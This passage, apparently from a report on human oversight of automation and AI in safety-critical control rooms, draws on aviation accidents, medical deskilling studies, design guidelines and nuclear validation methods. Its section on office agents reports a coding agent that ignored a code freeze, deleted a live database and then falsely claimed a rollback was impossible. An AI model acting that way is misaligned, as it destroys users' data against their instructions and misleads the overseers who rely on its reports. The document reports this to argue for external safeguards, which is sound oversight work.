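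A push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot in any mode except landing and go-around. The manual described the override as protection against a faulty autopilot but prohibited pilots from overriding one that was working normally. The commission thought pilots could read this as both recommending and prohibiting an override. It also suggested that the captain's experience on the Boeing 747 might have led him to believe he could keep overriding the autopilot.

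No alarm sounded as the stabiliser moved. Airbus originally designed an audible warning that also worked in automatic flight. When British regulators asked for fewer excessive warnings during automatic landings, the company removed the sound for all flight on autopilot.

Similar conflicts had caused three serious incidents between 1985 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus issued a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard on the controls in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when the aircraft's flight computers needed repair. The commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the aircraft from getting into this condition. The commission also blamed the crew's coordination, their understanding of the automation and the design of the lever.

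The crew at Nagoya could have disconnected the autopilot completely and landed, or let it climb safely without pushing against it. Sharing control with it was more dangerous than either option. An override should therefore transfer every control that affects the same movement and show the operator any correction the automation has left in place. The captain took over without knowing where the stabiliser was. In a grid control room, an operator who takes over Substation 14 needs to know whether the AI can still change the output of the power station that feeds that substation.

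### Who has the final say

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's commands before the control surfaces move, so designers can choose whether to let pilots exceed protective limits. Airbus uses hard limits, which in normal operation prevent the pilot from stalling, overspeeding or overstressing the aircraft. Boeing's 777 uses soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by pulling hard enough, though the controls get heavier and warnings sound.

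Hard limits make it easy for pilots to get close to an aircraft's maximum performance in an emergency. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a report for the US pilots' union, describes flight tests in which pilots pulled up as if to avoid a mountain. In the Airbus A330, they could pull the stick all the way back and the computers would keep the aircraft within its limits. They reached their targets faster and more consistently than in the 777, which has soft limits, and the soft limits gave no clear performance advantage. The test pilots still preferred soft limits. Rogers calls this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility that an emergency might require something the designers hadn't foreseen.

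Airbus (2023) reports that accidents involving loss of control in flight are 89 percent lower for the latest generations of aircraft with flight-envelope protection. This is good evidence for protection, though newer aircraft have other improvements too. It is weak evidence for hard limits in particular, because Airbus includes the Boeing 777 and 787 in this group, and their protection does not use hard limits.

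Rogers gives examples of situations that designers failed to foresee. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw and skimmed along the water on the runway. Its computers required weight on both main wheels before allowing reverse thrust, and the pilots could not overrule them. By the time the brakes and reversers became available, there was too little runway left. Early F-16 fighters had hard limits that left pilots without enough control to escape a particular kind of stall, so they had to eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override.

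Bad data can also trigger a protective system. On 7 October 2008 one of three data units on a Qantas A330 began sending false readings, and the flight computers pitched the aircraft down. *In-flight upset* (2011), by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The case shows that the computers can be wrong, but it is weaker evidence for an override, because the first command lasted less than two seconds, too short for a pilot to do much about it. The manufacturer responded by improving how the computers handled such readings. The ATSB knew of no other such case in 28 million flight hours.

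The 2009 landing on the Hudson River supports both sides. The official findings, published by the FAA, credit the captain with starting an auxiliary power unit, which kept the stall protection working after both engines failed. But the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* reports that the same protection inhibited his final attempt to raise the nose before touchdown. He was flying slowly, and the wings were already close to stalling. More freedom might have let him soften the impact, or it might have led the aircraft to stall just above the water.

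A hard limit makes sense when crossing it is almost never right and the system can reliably detect where the limit lies. For example, an interlock that prevents anyone from energising a line while a crew is working on it should be very hard to defeat. But an operator may reasonably overload a line beyond its thermal limit for ten minutes to prevent a blackout, so that limit can be soft for the operator and hard for the AI. In an emergency the operator may know something the designers didn't, whereas an AI outside its tested conditions is probably less reliable than usual.

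### Keeping the override separate

An override should work when the component it overrides has failed. Suppose the AI's computer freezes once in 10,000 hours. A stop command that passes through that computer fails with it. If the command instead uses separate equipment that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the computer and the stop command will both fail only about once in 10 million hours. This calculation holds only if the computer and the separate equipment share no power supply, network or sensor that could disable them together.

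Designers can miss ways that an emergency could disable the equipment operators need to handle it. Rogers describes an Airbus A300 whose cockpit displays temporarily disappeared during a violent upset, when the pilots needed them. A monitor had reset the displays because the aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, which the designers had assumed would never happen in flight.

The 777 has a guarded switch on the overhead panel that shuts off the primary flight computers and connects the pilot's controls more directly to the control surfaces. For the grid AI, a physical switch could block its commands at the substation while operators kept using the ordinary control system. The company should test this switch regularly, with the AI running, because a fault in a control that nobody uses can go unnoticed for years.

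The override also must be easy to reach but not easy to trigger by accident, as the lever at Nagoya was. A guard suits a drastic command that can wait a few seconds. For urgent commands, a stronger version of the usual movement may work better. On the MD-90 airliner, for example, a pilot who needs emergency thrust pushes the throttles forward through a bar that normally stops them.

### Keeping the skill to use it

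A working override is of little help to someone who can no longer do the task. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

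*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and the introduction of AI was still associated with lower detection after statistical adjustment.

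The researchers didn't assign examinations at random, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. The study is an early warning that routine AI use can weaken unaided performance, but it can't establish how much of the drop came from lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

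| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors doesn't rule out a fall of about 5 percentage points, to about 23 percent, which would be a little smaller than the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last period.

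The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors work without AI again. AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality in the later work of doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six endoscopists and relied on existing records.

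For a grid company, this is a reason to rotate operators through shifts in which they do the switching themselves. The AI can run in the background so that operators can compare its plans with their own afterwards. Neither colonoscopy study tested a practice schedule, so the company will have to find out how much practice its operators need by measuring their unaided performance. Ordinary shifts contain few emergencies, so operators also need a simulator to practise handling them, including taking over halfway through a switching sequence. Practice can restore operators' switching skills, but an operator who takes over at 16:40 still needs to learn what the AI has done since lunch.

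### One operator, many units

Companies that operate ships, vehicles or robots remotely would like one person to supervise several of them. This can be harder than the average workload suggests. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that noticing, understanding and acting correctly in a crisis can take ten minutes. Suppose each ship in a fleet needs ten minutes of help once every ten hours on average, at random times.

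| Ships per operator | Minutes busy per hour | Chance that another ship calls during a ten-minute case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 10 | 14% |
| 30 | 30 | 38% |

An operator responsible for ten ships would be idle for 50 minutes of an average hour, but about one case in seven would overlap with another. A manager who looked only at workload might assign the operator twenty more ships.

Assuming that calls arrive at random times is also optimistic, because fog, a failed communications link or a faulty software update can affect many ships at once, just as several Waymo cars made the same mistake at road closures. If each call takes t minutes to handle and each ship can safely wait W minutes for its call to be resolved, one operator can handle at most W / t simultaneous calls, rounded down. With t = 10 and W = 25, one operator can handle two calls, because a third would take 30 minutes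 to resolve. A fleet in which six ships might call at once therefore needs three operators available.

A good safe state may help more than a faster diagnosis. If a ship can hold its position in open water for three hours, one operator has time, in theory, for 18 cases. The same ship in a narrow channel might have only five minutes, which is less than a single case takes, so it would need an operator who was already following it. The number of ships per operator should therefore change during the voyage, and a company shouldn't assume that someone who managed ten ships comfortably at sea can manage all ten entering harbour at the same time.

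## Which productivity-software guidelines carry over

A team that designs screens for the grid AI will probably include people who have built productivity software, meaning office, communication, search and coding tools in which users can easily notice and reverse most errors. They will bring that software's design rules with them. Some of those rules work just as well in a control room, but others would make it more dangerous.

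### How Microsoft made its 18 guidelines

In 1990 Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich proposed heuristic evaluation, a cheap way to find faults in an interface. A few specialists inspect the interface against a short list of general rules, or heuristics, and note every violation. Nielsen's later list of ten heuristics includes keeping users informed about the system's status, being consistent, preventing errors and giving people an easy way out of a mistake.

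These guidelines fit AI products badly. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019) points out that a system that learns may respond differently to the same input from one week to the next, which breaks the rule about consistency. Such a system also makes errors too often for designers to prevent them all.

The researchers, nearly all of them at Microsoft, collected 168 candidate recommendations from industry guidance, public articles and research papers. They grouped these into 35 concepts and dropped any that were too vague (such as "build trust"), too specific or not particular to AI. Eleven team members then looked for examples of the remaining 20 in 13 products and reduced the list to 18.

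Next, 49 people who worked in or studied interface design tested the list on 20 popular consumer products, including email services, shopping sites, voice assistants and fitness trackers. Each person took one product and looked for examples of it following or breaking each guideline. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 examples. The product followed the guideline in 313 and broke it in 277, while 89 fell in between. In the other 106, the tester thought the guideline didn't apply. Finally, 11 experts compared old and new wordings of nine guidelines and preferred the new wording for eight of them.

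This is good evidence that designers can understand the guidelines and that the guidelines are relevant to ordinary products. But a "violation" was a designer's opinion that a product had broken a guideline, and nobody measured how often users made mistakes, so the results don't show that following the guidelines reduces errors.

How the team shortened its list also matters for control rooms. Two of the original 20 guidelines covered "informing the user when to take control" and handing a task back to a person when that made sense. The team found few applications of either, decided that both were instances of "scope services when in doubt", and removed them as separate guidelines. That was reasonable for email filters and photo albums, which rarely hand anything over, but a shortage of examples in consumer products is very weak evidence about whether a pilot needs these guidelines.

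Amershi and colleagues also left out Horvitz's principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainty before acting, because a designer can't check it by looking at a screen. A team could therefore follow all 18 guidelines without ever deciding which actions its AI may take. The researchers wrote that high-risk or highly regulated areas, such as semi-autonomous vehicles and robot-assisted surgery, might require specialised guidelines.

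Google and Apple published longer lists in the same year. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counted 113 guidelines from Google and 59 from Apple, and found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its set. One guideline in the combined collection advises designers to avoid showing results when confidence is low. This prevents some poor recommendations in a shopping app, but in a control room it could hide the first weak sign of a fault.

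### Later tests

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) used a separate survey for each guideline, with 1,300 participants in total. Each participant read descriptions of two fictional products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it, and rated both. *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021), which analysed the same data, gives the example of a presentation coach. One version told users that it would comment on their speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate language, while the other promised only to improve their style.

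Two of the surveys failed because the descriptions didn't make the difference between the products noticeable. In almost all of the other 16, participants preferred the product that followed the guideline. When they preferred the other product, it was mostly because of concerns about privacy and trust, or personal taste.

The researchers limited the surveys to productivity software. They reasoned that autonomous vehicles and healthcare products can cause extreme harm, so experts should evaluate them instead of consumers. Participants rated only how they expected to feel about a product and how useful and trustworthy they thought it would be. They did not use a working product, so they had no chance to make mistakes with one.

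In the survey on explanations, the 63 participants expected to feel significantly more in control of the product that followed the guideline. That product had a button for requesting an explanation, but the participants never saw one. A similar button might reassure a grid operator about a switching plan without making the operator any better at judging it.

A more recent survey, *What Should I Do?* (2026), tested a different set of guidelines, for using AI in software engineering. Developers at Microsoft and the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines after a one-year wait, which helps check whether the advice goes out of date or suits only technology companies. But the survey covered only software development, and ratings again can't show whether the advice prevents errors.

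Microsoft still calls the 18 guidelines "evidence-based best practices" on its web page for designers, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. This is fair for office software, as long as readers understand that the evidence is expert judgement and users' impressions.

### What nuclear reviewers check

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed guidance for a different purpose. Its staff review control-room designs to protect public safety, so they need criteria to check designs against. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) first described automation by how much it does, which functions it performs, how it processes information, its modes, whether duties can move between person and machine, and how reliable it is. They then reviewed research on how these properties affect people's performance and wrote guidelines on seven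 topics.

| Topic | A question it might raise about the grid AI | Closest Microsoft guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Automation displays | Does the screen show both the AI's activity and the equipment it is switching? | Show contextually relevant information |
| Interaction and control | Can the operator redirect the AI or stop it? | Support efficient correction |
| Automation modes | Can the operator tell which mode is active and what it changes? | None |
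| Automation levels | Does the display suit an AI that needs approval, or one that acts alone except in listed situations? | None |
| Adaptive automation | What causes a task to move from the AI to the operator? | Update and adapt cautiously |
| Error tolerance and failure management | Can the operator tell whether the AI or the grid has failed? | Scope services when in doubt |
| Integration | Does the AI's display fit in with the rest of the control room? | None |

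One published guideline deals with automation that hides a growing fault. In its example, a leaking tank looks normal until the pump can't keep up, and operators then have to work out quickly whether the automation or the tank is at fault. The guideline therefore requires that operators have an accurate picture of the automation together with the equipment it acts on. The 18 Microsoft guidelines do not require this.

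O'Hara and colleagues say that people should generally be in charge of the automation and able to redirect it, stop it and take over. But they allow automation to start a critical action by itself when people can't do so reliably in time, as with an emergency reactor shutdown.

The nuclear guidance draws on performance research and operating experience, which suit its purpose better than opinions about consumer products. However, its evidence has large gaps too. The researchers acknowledged that many studies involved students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop computers. They also found much less research on how to design displays for automation than on trust or levels of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed crews have filled part of the research gap since 2010, though their third experiment showed how badly a reasonable-looking display can work. NUREG-0700, the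 NRC's main handbook for reviewing control rooms, has included a section on automation since its 2020 revision.

### Thirteen studies out of 481 records

Research on AI in particular was even scarcer when DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, looked for it. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) searched two databases for work published between January 2011 and April 2023. Only 13 of the 481 records were peer-reviewed studies in which the intended users tried a specific AI system in a safety-critical industry.

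Eight of the 13 came from healthcare. Construction, highway construction, automated driving, nuclear energy and space contributed one each, and none came from power grids, railways or shipping. Some of the systems, such as a chatbot that helps patients diagnose themselves, had no trained operator. Most of the studies relied on questionnaires, interviews or observation, and far fewer used objective measures such as task results.

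The number 13 makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is because the search required the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It would have missed much of the older research on autopilots and process control, which is often just as relevant to an operator's job.

Several studies have appeared since the search ended. Amazu and colleagues tested AI support in a simulated chemical plant, TenneT's operators tried GridOptions, and ships' navigators interpreted a collision-avoidance system. EUROCONTROL has written 165 requirements for AI in aviation. The colonoscopy studies went further than most by measuring what doctors found with and without AI. None of this work compared a control-room display that follows one of Microsoft's guidelines with one that breaks it. Any judgement about which guidelines carry over therefore has to rely on reasoning from accidents and related experiments.

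### Eighteen guidelines in a control room

Microsoft's guidelines suit a product with reversible errors and a single user who is free to stop using it, gives it frequent feedback, and faces no deadline. A music app meets all five conditions, but the grid AI doesn't reliably meet any of them.

The table below classifies each guideline under these assumptions. A guideline carries over if it is still good advice in a control room, needs changing if its aim is right but the usual way of applying it is unsafe, and conflicts if following it would undermine supervision.

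| Guideline | Verdict | Assumption that fails | What to do for the grid AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make clear what the system can do | Carries over | None | Show what the AI may do now, in its current mode |
| 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Needs changing | Frequent feedback | Give error rates for each kind of situation, and show where there is too little data |
| 3. Time services based on context | Needs changing | No deadline | Count back from the last time to decide, even if the operator is busy |
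| 4. Show contextually relevant information | Carries over | None | Highlight the affected lines on the usual grid diagram |
| 5. Match relevant social norms | Carries over | None | Use the control room's own terms, colours and procedures |
| 6. Mitigate social biases | Carries over | None | Check whether the AI's plans repeatedly cut off the same districts |
| 7. Support efficient invocation | Carries over | None | Let the operator request a plan in one step |
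| 8. Support efficient dismissal | Needs changing | Free choice to use the tool | Keep the overload on screen after the operator rejects a plan for it |
| 9. Support efficient correction | Needs changing | Reversible errors | Let operators correct a plan before it starts, and prepare a way back |
| 10. Scope services when in doubt | Needs changing | No deadline | Warn early, move to a safe state and confirm who is taking over |
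| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Needs changing | No deadline, reversible errors | Show evidence that the operator can check before the AI acts |
| 12. Remember recent interactions | Needs changing | One user | Keep one history that passes to the next shift |
| 13. Learn from user behavior | Conflicts | One user, frequent feedback | Keep the AI's behaviour the same for every operator |
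| 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Carries over | None | Install updates only after testing and approval |
| 15. Encourage granular feedback | Needs changing | Frequent feedback | Send comments to engineers, who can look for patterns across shifts |
| 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Carries over | None | Warn the operator that editing a plan suspends the AI at that substation |
| 17. Provide global controls | Needs changing | One user | Let any operator stop the AI, but only a supervisor widen its scope |
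| 18. Notify users about changes | Carries over | None | Tell every operator before their next shift |

Eight guidelines carry over, nine need changing and one conflicts. The assumptions behind the guidelines matter more than these totals, because another system could meet some of those assumptions. For example, a hospital tool that suggests appointment times has reversible errors and few urgent deadlines, so easy dismissal of its suggestions would suit it well.

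### Capabilities and context

Telling users what a system can do is at least as important in a cockpit as in a slide editor. Pilots of the 737 MAX didn't know that MCAS existed, and pilots of the Boeing 777 didn't know that automatic speed protection stopped working in HOLD. A product's name can also mislead people about its capabilities. Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that the name "Autopilot" suggests more than Tesla's system can do.

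Microsoft places this guideline in a group called "initially", for when a person starts using a product. A single introduction is not enough for the grid AI, because its scope changes during the shift. At 16:00 it is allowed to switch lines, but after its fourth action at 16:10 it can only propose actions. The statement of what it can do therefore has to stay on the screen and change with the mode.

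The guideline to show relevant context also carries over, but an operator needs that context in addition to the overall picture. A search engine can fill the page with nearby showings when someone types a film title, because the user has no other task there. A grid operator who sees only the overloaded line may miss a second problem at the other end of the network. *When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026), a master's thesis on displays for the oil and gas industry, similarly describes how too much information increases mental load, while filtering too aggressively can weaken situation awareness. Highlighting the relevant part of a fixed diagram avoids most of this conflict, because the rest of the diagram stays visible.

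### Doubt, dismissal and explanation

When an office program can't determine what its user wants, it can safely do less. Autocomplete can offer four words instead of inserting one, and the user loses a second or two. In a control room, doing less may leave nobody in charge of a task. Suppose the grid AI's confidence drops during a storm and it stops managing a corridor where a line will disconnect in 20 minutes. An operator who needs 35 minutes to take over can't prevent the disconnection, even if the AI clearly announces that it has stopped.

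Reducing a service and alerting a person to take over are therefore separate functions, and designers have to test both. On Asiana flight 214, the autothrottle stopped controlling speed, but no cockpit alert effectively prompted the crew to take over. The autothrottle stopped because of a mode change rather than uncertainty, but a system that reduces its service because of uncertainty can also fail to alert its operator effectively. This is a strong reason to restore "informing the user when to take control" as a separate guideline.

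The guideline to make dismissal easy depends on users being free to ignore the product. One of Microsoft's testers approved of shopping recommendations because they were easy to scroll past. Operators can't ignore the AI's warnings, because responding to them is part of the job. They still need a quick way to clear a bad proposal from the screen so that it doesn't block better information. One click should remove the proposal or silence the sound, but the overload itself should stay visible until somebody has dealt with it.

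Operators also can rarely choose to stop using a tool. When Swissgrid's staff hardly used its advisory tool, the company turned it into an autopilot. In a consumer product, the developers would have seen low use as a sign that something was wrong. Control-room operators need another way to report that a tool isn't helping.

The guideline on explanations covers why the system "did" something, so the explanation can come afterwards. This works for a driver, who can read "fastest route" after setting off and turn round if the route looks wrong. But an operator has to judge a switching plan before 14:50 and may be unable to reverse it in time. In the transparency experiments, more detail mostly helped people accept good advice, so the system should show evidence against the plan first and can give the AI's reasons later.

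### Learning from each operator

Personalisation is useful when one person uses a product every day. If someone skips jazz 50 times, a music app can reasonably stop suggesting it. The same approach would be dangerous in the grid AI, even if every operator liked the result.

Suppose the night operator keeps dismissing warnings about Substation 9 because a crew is working there and the readings are meaningless. The AI learns to move these warnings to a second screen. The crew finishes at 06:00 and the day operator starts at 07:00. If Substation 9 then develops a real fault, the warning appears on a screen that the day operator has no reason to open. If the AI instead learned separate preferences for each person, two operators discussing a fault would be looking at different displays.

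The feedback is also too rare to learn from safely. Suppose operators normally reject half of all plans for one corridor because of unrelated issues such as maintenance. Three rejections in a row would then happen by chance one time in eight. A music app could soon collect another 50 examples, but the grid AI might need years.

Personalisation also makes the display hard to approve. If software can switch ten features on or off for each operator, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible displays. A company that tested one in its simulator would know little about the other 1,023, some of which might hide a warning that another operator relies on.

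There is a reasonable case for some adaptation. Bach and colleagues found that fitting the interface to its users was one factor in how people worked with AI. Designers can do much of this before approval, for instance by giving the shift supervisor and the switching operator different standard displays. After approval, the display can change according to fixed rules, such as one that opens an overview when an alarm flood begins.

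Öberg reached a similar position after interviewing eight operators. Her six design principles favour constrained, predictable adaptation that keeps information in familiar places and leaves authority with the operator. Six designers tried the principles in a workshop, but nobody has tested them in a working display. Even in office software, some respondents to Li and colleagues' surveys thought personalisation might be limiting.

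### Newer guidance for AI agents

Since 2019, office software has gained agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2019 guidelines were mainly for bounded tasks such as search and recommendations. It reviews 106 papers and proposes 14 principles for agents.

Some of these guidelines are close to control-room practice. People should be able to override an agent at any point, and designers should value consistent behaviour above accuracy, because users can learn to compensate for predictable errors but not random ones. Designers should also prevent unhealthy dependency. When three evaluators rated nine agents on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed), the agents averaged −1.22 on this principle. The researchers were concerned partly with emotional dependence on chatbots, but they also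 want designers to preserve users' competence, which operators lose when automation does all the work.

Other principles would need changing. Zhu and colleagues advise agents to respond to requests by default instead of intervening, because people dislike non-urgent interruptions. They also cite research in which failing to act damaged trust less than acting wrongly. That can't be the general ranking of errors in a control room, because an AI that misses a dangerous overload may do more harm than one that raises ten false alarms, even if the false alarms annoy operators more.

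Microsoft's *UX design for agents* says that traditional design principles don't fully address agents, and proposes new ones. It calls for "full transparency" but also says agents should be "(mostly) invisible". For an agent that sorts email, this could mean staying out of the way, but invisibility would be dangerous in a cockpit, as MCAS showed.

### The case for one set of principles

The main reason to expect general principles to hold everywhere is that people have the same limits of memory and attention wherever they work. Some control rooms already use these principles. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) contains rules for the control room of Fermilab, an American particle accelerator laboratory, based partly on usability heuristics from the Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy Nielsen co-founded. Consistency matters a great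 deal there because many developers build parts of the interface over many years, and each unnecessary difference gives operators more to learn.

Shneiderman likewise uses one framework for everything from film recommendations to aircraft. He argues that designers should usually seek high levels of both automation and human control. He finds interlocks in both household appliances and aircraft: one keeps a self-cleaning oven's door shut while the oven is hot, and another prevents pilots from reversing a jet engine's thrust in the air. Zhu and colleagues add that such principles should outlast any particular technology because they describe the relationship between a person and a machine.

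A shared set also lets designers learn from other industries' accidents. But designers can rarely use a general principle to judge whether a particular display is good enough. The word "HOLD" arguably satisfied Nielsen's rule about showing the system's status, because it was accurate and in plain view. Interlocks are also sound in general, but in Warsaw one kept pilots from using an airliner's thrust reversers when they needed them. Choosing the right condition for that interlock took knowledge of wet runways as well as interface design.

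Shneiderman accepts that airbags and pacemakers are exceptions, which have to act without human control because there is no time for it. He also says that life-critical systems may have irreversible consequences. Different systems can therefore need opposite designs within his framework.

### The case for separate guidance

Domain-specific guidance can specify what general principles leave open. A train can usually stop and wait, but an airliner has to keep flying, so "degrade gracefully" means something different for each. Regulators also need requirements precise enough to tell when a company hasn't met them. A reviewer can check whether a display shows the automation and the tank together, but would struggle to prove that a display doesn't show relevant context.

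Fermilab's guide supports this view even though it uses general heuristics. It adds detailed rules on colours, symbols, navigation and alarms, based partly on interviews with operators. It also puts operators' needs ahead of those of physicists and engineers, and warns that designing for everyone equally "risks diluting usability". Designers of a consumer product with a single display for millions of people can't easily prioritize one group of users in this way.

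Most domains don't have enough research to support their own guidance. DNV found only 13 studies across all safety-critical industries, so a railway that accepted only railway evidence would have almost no evidence to use. It would also risk repeating mistakes that other industries already know about. For example, automation that hid a growing fault caused trouble in a Boeing 747, and the nuclear guidance warns about the same problem in a water tank.

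It makes sense for industries to share principles but set their own requirements. All of them can follow the principle "Tell people what the automation has stopped doing", for example, while each decides how much warning its operators need, which states are safe and who may change a limit.

### When office software needs stricter rules

Some office agents now take actions that are hard to reverse. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database anyway. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

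According to the agent's later messages, the data could not be rolled back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its restore function and add a mode in which the agent could only discuss and plan.

These measures are familiar in safety-critical engineering. The code freeze was only an instruction to the AI, and nothing outside the AI enforced it. Separating the databases sets a limit that the agent's mistakes can't remove. A planning-only mode, like an advisory grid tool, proposes changes without making them. The agent's wrong statement about the rollback shows why people need an independent way to find out what has happened and what they can still do.

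The case also shows that a product's industry is a poor guide to the rules the product needs. Lemkin had no urgent deadline and could stop using Replit whenever he liked, so those two assumptions held. But reversing the error depended on a restore function that he had been told wouldn't work, and the data concerned many other people.

Lemkin's incident doesn't show that all office agents need the full set of control-room practices. Nobody was injured, he recovered the data, and one case doesn't show how often such incidents happen. Requiring a two-step confirmation for every edited file would also probably teach Claude Code users to click twice without reading, since they already approve 93 percent of its permission requests.

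The rules should instead depend on the action. If wrongly deleting a live database does 10,000 units of harm and delaying a correct deletion does 10, Horvitz's threshold is 0.999, the same as for the non-urgent breaker. The agent should therefore be unable to delete live data without a person's approval, and the company should regularly test that it can restore a backup. An undo button is enough for edits to a draft that the software saves every minute.

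## Testing whether operators can supervise the system

Even if a company limits its AI's actions, requires approval and designs its displays carefully, its operators may still approve a plan that overloads line 19. To find out whether they would, the company has to test them with such a plan in a simulator. DNV's reviewers found few studies of this kind in any safety-critical industry, so each company will have to collect most of the evidence itself.

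### Five stages of testing

Testing can begin before there is any software, while changes are still cheap. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, recommend assessing an aviation AI repeatedly as it matures. They warn that a team that puts this off may face an expensive redesign or miss hazards. For the grid AI, the stages might be:

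| Stage | Grid example | A problem it could reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | List what an operator must see, decide and do between 14:30 and 14:50 | No screen shows the maintenance schedule | Whether a person can do it all in time |
| Walkthrough | Operators talk through past incidents using drawings of the screens | They think "ADVISORY" means the AI is still switching | How they act under pressure |
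| Part-task experiment | Operators judge 40 plans, some of them wrong, on one of two displays | One display makes the effect on line 19 easy to miss | Whether they would notice it during an alarm flood |
| Full simulation | Whole crews run a simulated network for a shift | Two people each assume the other has checked the plan | How they will act after a year with the AI |
| Monitoring in service | The company tracks missed errors and slow responses | Performance drops after a software update | How people handle emergencies that haven't happened |

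Part-task experiments are a good way to compare designs, but they need more trials than people tend to expect. If operators miss 20 percent of bad plans with one display and 10 percent with another, an experiment needs about 200 independent trials with each display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### Integrated system validation

The nuclear industry has a well-developed method for the fourth stage, called integrated system validation. Real crews run a full simulator with the final displays, procedures and staffing, and testers compare the crews' performance with criteria set in advance. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) set out the method for the NRC, and it is now part of the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012).

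Before the crews arrive, the company compares its displays with the task analysis. It looks for information that operators need but can't find, and for displays that no task requires, since these add clutter. It fixes the significant problems before validation begins, so that the validation tests the finished design.

Many of the NRC's criteria guard against results that make a system look better than it is. The validation team can't include anyone who worked on the design. The participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers, and the company shouldn't choose crews known to be good or reuse people from earlier evaluations. GridOptions' usability score wouldn't meet these criteria because it came partly from hand-picked operators.

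Crews train until their performance stops improving, but they don't practise the test scenarios. The simulator reproduces the control room's noise and the normal delays in its data. It also includes displays that the scenarios don't require, because neighbouring displays can affect how people use the ones they need.

The NRC warns companies not to favour scenarios that are easy to run, follow the textbook or will probably end well. The sample should include failed displays, automatic systems that need watching, and sudden changes from quiet to busy periods. One of the NRC's examples is a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak into a part of the plant that is normally clean. Radiation monitors would usually reveal the leak, but they have failed too. The crew has to work out the cause from slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other explanations.

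Random assignment works badly with a handful of crews, because one crew could easily get most of the hard scenarios. The NRC therefore wants testers to deliberately balance the scenarios and their order across crews. Some measures determine whether the design passes, and the company must resolve any failure on these before the design is accepted. Other measures only help explain what happened.

*Development of a Tool Kit for Integrated System Validation* describes this process as labour-intensive and its criteria as general enough to confuse the analysts who apply them. The model also predates most of today's machine-learning systems, so a company that adopts it for an AI has to add suitable failures to the tests.

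### Failures to inject

Failures that leave the screen looking normal are more important to test than AI crashes. Crashes are easy to test, but operators will probably notice them.

| Failure | How testers create it | Evidence the operator could use | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong advice | The plan relieves line 31 but assumes that line 20 is in service | A phone call from the crew working on line 20 | Reject the plan or correct the assumption before 14:50 |
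| Missing advice | The AI gives no warning of an overload | The line's rising load on the grid diagram | Find the overload and relieve it without the AI |
| Stale data | The wind forecast freezes at 11:00 | The forecast's time stamp and the live wind readings | Stop using the AI's projections until the forecast updates |
| First failure after long reliable running | Any of the above, after months of sound advice | The same evidence | The same response |

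Every scenario has to contain enough evidence for a competent operator to catch the failure. If nothing in the room contradicts a bad plan, missing the failure is weak evidence that the operator is incompetent, and the company needs a different safeguard. The system must also give plenty of sound advice during the test, or a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

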